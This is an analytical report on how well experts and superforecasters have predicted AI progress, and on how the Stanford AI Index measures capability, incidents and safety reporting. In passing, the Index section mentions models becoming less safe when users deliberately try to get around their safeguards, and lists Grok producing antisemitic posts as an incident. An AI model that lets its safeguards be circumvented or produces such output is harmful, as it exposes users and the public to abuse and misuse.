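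The forum user Yarrow Bouchard noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal described it in December 2025 in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. titotal argues that panelists probably didn't work through anything like this in the middle of a long survey, and that many answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had answered the simpler question. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages, with no reminder of the question at the end. The institute's own paper described the question one way in the main text and another way in a footnote.

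After discussing the criticism with titotal, the institute corrected its paper, which now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the question, arguing that a direct question about the chance of rapid progress could never be scored, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Predictions of the panel's vote can be scored. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the paper, said that asking panelists to predict the vote also separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what they expect their peers to say. Karger also said the error doesn't undermine the paper's five main findings, because each rests on several questions.

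titotal accepts the need for questions that can be scored, and agrees that the rest of the paper stands. But the example of Dana and Eli shows why a single question can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. titotal suggests asking panelists directly for the chance of each scenario, and then asking separately how the panel will vote. This would be a cheap improvement. The correction makes the paper's description accurate, but it can't recover which question each person had in mind, so the 23% is not usable as a probability.

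The method comes from *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which proposes *reciprocal scoring*, in which skilled forecasters predict each other's judgments, to reward careful thinking about events that are too distant to check. A forecaster can earn a good score by sharing the group's mistakes. That risk is smaller when forecasters predict how the group will vote in 2030, after seeing five more years of AI, than when they predict what the others think now.

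Bouchard separately objected that the slow scenario already assumes a lot of progress. It includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional human help. The median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032, and a usually optimistic analyst at Morgan Stanley expected general-purpose ones around 2035. A panelist who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could only choose "slow", and the label may have led others to treat that scenario as the minimum.

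This is persuasive for robots but less so for software. In the slow scenario, AI completes about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. By May 2026, more than four years before the scenario's deadline, the testing organisation METR had measured a model that succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert about three hours. One of the panel's organisers said that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. People evidently read the same description very differently, which is a problem for the question regardless of who is right about robots.

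Good Judgment, the company that supplied the superforecasters, has also complained about how the institute reports its results. A February 2026 summary of Wave 5 described superforecasters as the group most optimistic about AI forecasting, because their median date for AI beating their own score on a forecasting benchmark was 2028, two years before the experts' date. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the summary left out the full report's caveat that many of those who gave early dates thought the benchmark favoured AI. One reason was that many of its questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a reason to play down AI forecasting. But the complaint is fair, since the date alone doesn't show how much the forecasters thought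 AI beating their score would mean.

### Forecasts that depend on a scenario

The slow and rapid scenarios matter beyond Wave 1, because the institute has built later forecasts on similar ones. In Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

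| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Combining these into one overall risk requires the probability of each scenario, and the panel's only published figure for that is the disputed one. If we leave out the moderate scenario for simplicity, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give a risk by 2100 of about 3.8% (0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2%). Dana's 4% would give 2.3%.

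The same panelists thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. Experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2031, which makes the overall chance by then about 16%. The risk specialists in the Delphi study gave higher probabilities than this for single categories of risk over a similar period, which may reflect their broader definition of catastrophe and how the study recruited them.

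Wave 10, which closed on 7 July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The median expert forecast that US life expectancy would reach 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Forecasts of life satisfaction barely differed between the scenarios.

These gaps may not be due entirely to faster AI, because a forecast of what will happen *if* progress is rapid isn't a forecast of what rapid progress will cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes this as a known flaw of conditional forecasts. A world with rapid progress might also have fierce competition between countries and weak regulation, which could raise the risk of catastrophe by themselves. Many panelists gave a causal reason in their written answers, that rapid progress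 leaves society less time to adapt. Part of the gap therefore probably reflects the effect of speed, but the forecasts don't measure how large that part is.

Events will not settle most of these forecasts either. At most one scenario can come true, so the Forecasting Research Institute will never be able to score the answers that assumed another, and it can't award panelists prizes for forecasts about 2100. The institute plans to identify who is most accurate on questions that resolve soon, then look at those people's long-run forecasts. A one-off survey can't do this, but early results could mislead. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert has already been too cautious about at least one coding benchmark. While AI keeps beating expectations, the people with the best scores will include some who understood why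 and some who always guess high. The institute will need questions on which progress falls short of expectations to tell them apart.

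## Forecasts that have come due

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI in 2042 or 2050. But experts have also predicted test scores, company revenue and specific achievements, and many of those predictions have reached their deadlines. Forecasters have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and in mathematics, while their record on its wider effects is mixed.

### How a forecast earns a score

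The monthly panel uses the Brier score, a squared-error penalty averaged over all of a person's forecasts. In this invented example, two people each forecast two events, and only the first event happens.

| Forecaster | Chance given to the first event | Chance given to the second event | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 80% | 30% | (0.2² + 0.3²) / 2 = 0.065 |
| Gus | 50% | 50% | (0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.25 |

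A lower Brier score is better. A forecaster who is certain and always right scores 0, while random guesses between 0% and 100% score about 0.33 (Levermore 2023, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*).

The Brier score hardly distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 1% gets a penalty of 0.98 and one who gave it 10% gets 0.81, although the second thought it ten times as likely. The logarithmic score, −ln(p) for the probability p given to what happened, distinguishes between them more clearly, with penalties of 4.6 and 2.3.

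A single median date can't be scored usefully. If someone gives high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, the forecast's Brier score in 2042 will be 0.25 whether or not HLMI has arrived. Analysts need many such dates so they can check whether about half of the events happened by their medians. Even with 20 unrelated events and perfectly calibrated forecasters, the number that happened by their medians would fall anywhere from 6 to 14 about 96% of the time by chance. AI tasks are related, since one new method can make several of them possible, so a reliable test would need more than 20.

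### Tasks that researchers dated in 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. Patrick Levermore checked their answers in early 2023. Adding up the probabilities, Levermore estimated that the researchers had expected AI to manage about nine of the tasks within five and a half years, and judged that it had managed ten. In the corrected version of Levermore's analysis, their forecasts have a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything correspondingly sooner, so on the whole they had the pace about right.

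The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would be achieved. Giving every task a 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored about 0.22. This comparison is slightly unfair to the researchers, because Levermore rounded their forecasts. A task with a 10% chance after three years and a 50% chance after ten, for example, counted as 10% likely at five and a half. Levermore rates their ability to pick the right tasks more highly, because randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks gave a much worse score, but that was based on a single shuffle.

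AI has progressed faster than the surveyed researchers expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. The table compares some forecasts from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* and the 2023 survey with what has happened since.

| Task | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Late |
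| Beat novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of practice | 2016 | 2023 | Late |
| Fine-tune a language model unaided | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Early |
| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Early |

The first two count as late because *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that, as of October 2023, they would still imply substantial progress. The evidence on fine-tuning (training an existing model further for a particular purpose) comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that includes fine-tuning GPT-2. By the end of 2025, a model had beaten the human experts' average on RE-Bench, though the published score covers only five of the seven problems.

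For 20 of the 32 tasks, researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI at least a 50% chance of success within ten years. Those dates had all passed by the summer of 2026, so anyone repeating Levermore's exercise now could check all 20 forecasts, compared with eight in 2023. Some of the judgments would still be debatable, because the question is whether a leading lab could do the task within a year if it chose to, and labs don't announce everything they could do. Levermore's estimate of the number of tasks achieved by 2023 ranged from 7 to 15.

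### Benchmark scores

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and then in mixed groups, and they could revise their forecasts along the way. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. For questions about the distant future, it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict each other's judgments.

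By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of them concerned AI test results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
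| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, in July 2025. Superforecasters had given the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%.

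Both groups overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 price was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times the actual amount. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

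Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, though still no better than extending the trend.

Sarma and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, which Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI performance on tests such as MATH. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters' forecasts had not.

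Experts' forecasts were still too low in late 2025. In a survey that closed on 20 December, the monthly panel forecast the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one recent set of problems, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

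However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. With so few problems, its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 58%. The question's rules also favour high results because the outcome depends on the best score on any one small set, so the 33% will stand even if models do worse on later sets.

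Even allowing for these objections, the forecast was too low. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53% in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That would be eight correct answers on a set of 15 problems. A model that solves only 14% of such problems on average would get eight or more right less than once in 2,000 tries.

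### A survey of AI enthusiasts

Respondents to a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains trends in AI, did better on benchmarks. The survey asked people at the end of 2024 to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people responded. AI Digest found them mainly through X and its newsletter, and they weren't typical of AI researchers. About three-quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less, according to the research group Epoch AI. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, while AI Impacts' respondents, answering at about the same time, said 2042. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

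| Question for the end of 2025 | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
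| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were about right overall, although the one for Cybench was 20 points too low. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

This result is less impressive because OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open. The survey ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench Verified score from 55% to 71.7%. Each increase was more than half of the total rise on that test up to the end of 2025. About two-thirds of the people on the survey's leaderboard made their forecasts after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

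Revenue was the bigger surprise. The median forecast was only about half of what the companies earned, even though the respondents expected faster progress than almost anyone. The survey's outdated starting figure explains only part of the error. It gave revenue as $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

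The respondents erred in the other direction on public concern. Epoch AI suspects that many of them just picked a low round number such as 1% or 2%. A few expected job losses and safety fears to push the figure above 5%.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These answers have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, mostly because respondents doubted that models would give amateurs real help with such weapons.

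### Famous problems in mathematics

Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that in 2023 AI Impacts' respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, and of solving a long-unsolved problem within 27 years. The example of such a problem was a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem. In the December 2024 round, the median date for a Millennium-type problem was about 2054, according to Todd.

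On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium problems. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). AI had already solved another Millennium problem that September, and hundreds of less famous open problems by October. The dates from the last two AI Impacts surveys were therefore too late by about 24 and 28 years.

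Human guidance can't explain the whole miss, though a strict reader could object that Alpöge guided Claude's approach. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI gave its model most of the problems behind its October results in a single prompt each.

The monthly panel avoided the ambiguity by asking whether AI would solve "or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2040. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert gave this a 60% chance. Todd gave a 7% chance of AI doing so by December 2027. The panel's Brier penalty is 0.16 and Todd's is 0.86, yet the same person could reasonably have made both forecasts. A forecast with a distant deadline can easily score fairly well even if the forecaster expected the event much later than it came.

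Todd attributes the mistake to not expecting AI to do so well on FrontierMath so quickly, and to believing there would be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

Todd's article, from October 2026, compares several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd suggests it would have been reasonable to assume that anything a leader promised within six months would take six to 18 months.

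The evidence on superforecasters and experts is firmer than the evidence on company leaders, because the monthly panel records its forecasts in advance. For example, most panelists expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by the end of 2026 on software tasks that take a person three hours, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that revenue had passed $100 billion by July. Leaders rarely give probabilities in their public statements, so any score of their accuracy depends on which statements the scorer counts and how literally the scorer reads them.

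Todd also checked their own predictions as a panelist. In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Of five panel forecasts, Todd counts three as inside the stated range and two as much too slow. The panel normally asks for ranges that should contain the outcome half the time, so three out of five is about what a good forecaster should get. Todd included some forecasts for the end of 2026 before the year was over, and one of them, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies, may turn out too high.

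Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. The other mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of percentage points. If scores rise by a steady multiple while they are low, a score that goes from 2% to 4% in one period will go from 10% to 20%, rather than 12%, in a later period of the same length.

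### From test scores to the economy and human-level AI

If forecasters underestimate how quickly AI improves on benchmarks, they may also underestimate how quickly it affects the economy. The revenue figures support this, as does a smaller result from the panel. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

But most forecasters expected little change in economic growth or employment by now, and Todd says they were right. AI companies can earn twice what people expected without visibly affecting growth, because revenue of $100 billion is tiny next to the world economy. Forecasts of larger effects haven't come due. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, reports on one survey whose respondents thought very fast AI progress could bring the highest growth since the Second World War and lower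 the share of people in the labour force.

The link between benchmarks and human-level AI is even weaker. RE-Bench was meant to measure how well AI can do AI research, but its problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves huge amounts of code and many things happening at once. People who agree about benchmarks can also disagree about what high scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who expected human-level AI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who thinks it is decades away.

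The AI Digest survey offers a partial test of this. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate in their forecasts for 2025 than those who expected it later. The AI Futures Project notes that accurate benchmark forecasts from a group whose median date for HLMI was 2030 would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for that year. The same evidence would equally support later dates, since the respondents who gave them forecast just as well. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no relationship in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

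Repeated errors in the same direction are still a reason to think people have underestimated the pace of AI research. The superforecasters in that tournament gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, and the experts gave 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The superforecasters were further off than the experts on all four AI tests, which counts somewhat against their later date.

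The errors in forecasts about mathematics don't imply similar errors in forecasts of HLMI. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the hardest remaining task. AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 put HLMI at 2042, 12 years before they expected machines to solve a Millennium-type problem. This isn't quite a contradiction, since machines could surpass mathematicians and still fail at problems that mathematicians had also failed to solve. But it suggests that famous problems in mathematics weren't the reason respondents didn't choose an earlier HLMI date. If physical work is the last obstacle, early success in mathematics brings HLMI closer only if it also speeds up robotics, where several of the 2016 forecasts were too optimistic.

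### Whether the questions were a fair sample

A question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can be answered "yes" in 2026, but not "no" until 2040. So anyone who reviews long-range forecasts today will find early successes and none of the failures. This applies to the panel's Millennium question and its forecasts of test scores for 2030. It also applies to the tournament's Olympiad question, which was about the year of the first gold medal, so only a success could settle it early. The AI Digest survey doesn't have this problem because all its questions had the same deadline.

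The findings of a review also depend on which subjects the questions cover. Forecasting questions need clear answers, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) warns that this makes them a poor match for messy real situations. Question writers like benchmarks because they give clear answers. Benchmarks are also what AI companies try hardest to improve, so a review made up mostly of benchmarks will tend to find fast progress. About half of the AI Digest survey dealt with benchmarks related to AI research, because its designers wanted to track a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development.

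Levermore's review has the fairest selection of tasks, since it covers all 32 on a list that AI Impacts drew up in 2016, including games and robotics. It is also the only review in which forecasters did not underestimate the pace of progress overall. This may be because it covers a broader range of tasks, or because it ended in early 2023, before most of the progress that surprised later forecasters. Scoring the same tasks again would help distinguish between these explanations.

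Todd chose which forecasts to discuss after seeing the outcomes of many of them, so the selection could favor the most striking ones. The panel's full set of questions for the end of 2026 will be a better test, because the institute wrote them in advance and disappointing results will count as much as impressive ones.

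## The Stanford AI Index: measuring a field from published data

Unlike the surveys, the AI Index relies mostly on existing data. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes it every year, and the ninth edition came out in April 2026. Its summary supports the usual conclusions that AI is progressing quickly and that safety work is falling behind. The evidence for rapid progress is better, though it goes out of date within months.

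### How the Index is put together

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* has nine chapters, on research and development, technical performance, responsible AI, the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and public opinion. A small staff produces it under an 18-member steering committee. Most members are academics, but four have ties to companies that develop AI models (Anthropic, Google, Salesforce and AI21 Labs). These companies have an interest in how the report portrays them, although the chapter on responsible AI is unflattering.

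Outside organisations also support the Index. HAI shows the logos of these "supporting partners" but doesn't say how much each contributes, so readers can't tell how much the report depends on any of them.

Seven organisations supplied data for the 2026 edition: Epoch AI, GitHub, Lightcast, LinkedIn, McKinsey, Quid and Zeki. Each covers different people or companies over a different period, as these four show:

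| Supplier | What the data cover | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Zeki | 658,000 AI specialists in 21 countries, not including China | 2010–2025 |
| Quid | AI companies that received more than $1.5 million in investment | 2015–2025 |
| Lightcast | Job postings from more than 51,000 websites | Since 2010 |
| McKinsey | 1,993 survey participants in 105 countries | June–July 2025 |

One of the report's headline figures, that 88% of organisations use AI, comes from McKinsey's survey. The figure covers only organisations whose staff answered the survey, and 38% of the participants work for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion.

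Stanford HAI can check some of the figures in the AI Index because its staff count research papers themselves. They also publish the raw data behind the charts. For benchmark scores, HAI relies on leaderboards, company papers and blog posts, and assumes that the scores companies report are accurate. The co-chairs warn in the report that independent tests don't always confirm those scores.

### Tracing one score

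One of the report's main findings is that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks rather than just answer questions, improved from about 12% to 66.3% on OSWorld. This benchmark consists of 369 tasks on a computer desktop, such as managing files or moving information between applications. Computer science students complete about 72% of them.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the Index's chapter on benchmarks, attributes the 66.3% to Claude Opus 4.5 and cites Epoch AI's data. Anthropic released that model on 24 November 2025, according to Buntz's *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). The result was therefore more than four months old when the Index came out.

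It may not have been the best score even for 2025. The AI Digest forecasting survey used 72.6% as the best OSWorld result at the end of that year, perhaps because it counted different kinds of systems. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% on a corrected version of the test, according to Digitalic's *GPT-5.4 supera l'uomo nei task desktop*. The best agent had therefore already passed human performance when the Index reported in April that agents were within six percentage points of it.

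Scores have risen further since then, and researchers have built harder versions of the test. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) gives the latest result on the original and introduces a version that also checks more than 2,800 intermediate steps. Digitalic's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a result that OpenAI published on part of a successor, OSWorld 2.0.

| Reported | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (the Index) | Claude Opus 4.5 | OSWorld | 66.3% |
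| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OSWorld-Verified | 75.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld | 83.4% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | OSWorld-Pro | 75.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | 72.6% |

The last two scores are lower only because the tests are different. On the original test, the best model now fails about one task in six, but someone who quotes the Index today will say that agents fail one in three.

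Epoch AI has also questioned how much OSWorld measures. According to Digitalic's summary of Epoch's criticisms, many tasks take a person only a few minutes. An agent can solve about 15% of the tasks by typing commands without using the graphical interface, and it can use short programs as shortcuts on another 30%. About 10% depend on live web pages, which change, so even two scores on the same version may not be fully comparable. The improvement isn't an illusion, but a score above the students' doesn't mean that an agent can do an office worker's job.

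The delay matters more than an ordinary measurement error because, while scores are rising, an old score always makes AI look less capable than it is. If the next edition comes out in April 2027, the 66.3% figure will be almost a year and a half old by then and still the Index's most recent. Statements about what AI can't do become outdated fastest, while the report's evidence that agents improved quickly remains useful.

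Readers also can't see models that companies use but haven't released. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Outsiders know this only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

Even a released model can be hard to measure from outside. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* explains that Anthropic offers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to all paying subscribers and has strong safeguards against misuse. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. A public test of Fable could therefore understate what the underlying model can do in those fields.

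### From the charts to the headlines

The same result can look quite different depending on how HAI presents it. To compare benchmarks with each other, its staff express the best model's score as a percentage of the human score:

relative score = (best model's score ÷ human score) × 100%

For OSWorld, this gives 66.3 ÷ 72.35, or about 92%. The same result can therefore be reported as a 66% success rate, 92% of human performance, or failure in about one in three attempts.

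For SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, the report's summary gives AI's score relative to the human baseline, which rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year. Stanford HAI repeats these numbers in the technical chapter in a sentence that leaves out the baseline, so a reader could easily conclude that AI now solves almost every problem. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the best models at the end of 2025, solved 80.9%.

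The headline about robots is more misleading. It compares an 89.4% success rate in software simulations with 12% in household tasks, but both figures come from simulations. The 12% is from BEHAVIOR-1K, whose simulated tasks the chapter's highlights call "real household tasks". These tasks are based on chores people said they would like robots to do, and are longer and more complicated than those in the other test. The gap shows that robots struggle with long chores, not that they do worse in real homes than in simulated ones.

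HAI also says up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid. The chart for this claim labels its vertical axis "Precision@50", which normally means the share of correct hits among the 50 items a detection method ranks highest. If the label is right, 42% is the share of invalid questions among the 50 the method ranked as most suspect, and the share in the whole benchmark is probably much lower.

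Saturation, where models score too high for a test to distinguish them, is better documented. The top 15 models on LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, all score within about four percentage points of each other. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the best score rose from 15% in 2024 to 93%. A line that flattens near the top of a chart therefore doesn't mean AI has stopped progressing.

### What "responsible AI" includes

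The Index covers safety under the heading of "responsible AI". Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) lists 14 qualities under that term, including safety, privacy, fairness, accuracy, explainability and environmental sustainability. Its definition of safety includes harm to people's mental well-being, political systems and human rights.

Research on catastrophic risk is a small part of responsible AI, and some of it is hard to classify. A company could make its hiring software fairer and publish its energy use without learning anything about whether a more advanced system would escape human control. It could also study that risk without doing either of those things, so an increase or shortage in one kind of work doesn't prove the same in the other.

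### Why reported incidents are rising

The best-known figure in the chapter is the number of AI incidents, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. The count comes from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. People submit cases, and editors decide whether AI played a large enough part. Stanford HAI considers the records reliable but warns that they over-represent English-language media and incidents that attract a lot of attention.

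The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second source, which uses software to find incidents in news reports in several languages. It recorded an average of 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, about eleven times the AI Incident Database's rate for 2025. The difference shows how much the total depends on the method, though both sources have recorded a sharp rise.

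Three things determine how many incidents a database receives:

reported incidents = amount of use × harmful events per use × share of harmful events that people report

Any of these could have produced the 55% rise in 2025. If people used AI twice as much as in 2024 and reported the same share of incidents, the number of harmful events per use would have fallen by about 22%. Greater media interest could also have raised the count without any increase in harm.

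A survey that HAI ran with McKinsey provides a partial check. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% of organisations said they had experienced an AI incident, but the share of those reporting three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents don't seem to have spread to more organisations, though those affected may have had more of them or become better at noticing them. The survey misses most harm to the public and excludes China.

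The incidents vary widely. HAI's examples include antisemitic posts by the chatbot Grok, fake videos of a Chinese actor that scammers used to deceive fans, and fraudulent copies of a bankrupt retailer's website. A rise in such cases is a good reason to work on preventing them, but it is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe, which could happen without a long series of smaller incidents first.

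### Which safety tests companies report

HAI also looked at which benchmark results developers publish for seven leading models. It chose nine tests of general capability and nine of responsible AI.

| Model | Capability tests reported | Responsible AI tests reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
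| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |

The developers reported 36 of 63 possible capability results but only 5 of 63 on responsible AI. This is good evidence that outsiders can't easily compare the safety of these models, but weaker evidence that companies neglect safety, since Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers also run internal tests and have people try to make their models misbehave. A company that uses a newer or private test gets a blank in the table.

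The choice of tests also matters. The AI Index counts Cybench as a responsible AI benchmark, but its technical chapter cites rising Cybench scores as an example of growing capability. A developer that publishes a high score gives outsiders useful information about the risk of misuse, but the score doesn't mean the model is safe.

Even when results exist, they may not distinguish between models. On HELM Safety, a collection of tests covering bias, self-harm, abusive requests and other topics, most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. On another benchmark, AILuminate, nearly every model becomes less safe when users deliberately try to get around the model's safeguards. The results list those models only by number, so customers can't use them to choose a model.

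The chapter's clearest sign of decline is the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies on how much they disclose about their models. It rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the latest round, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Stanford HAI concludes that companies became less transparent. That may be right, but the average score could also have fallen because different companies took part or the criteria became stricter. For example, leaving out the four lowest scorers would raise the 2025 average to 51. Separate averages for the companies that took part in both years would make the comparison much more convincing, but HAI doesn't give them.

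HAI acknowledges that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time do not exist, and that gaps in measurement limit the whole chapter. This makes its headline claim, that responsible AI isn't keeping pace with capability, hard to test. The report can show that capability scores are rising and that companies publish few safety results, but it has no common scale for comparing how fast the two are changing.

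### Counting responsible AI papers

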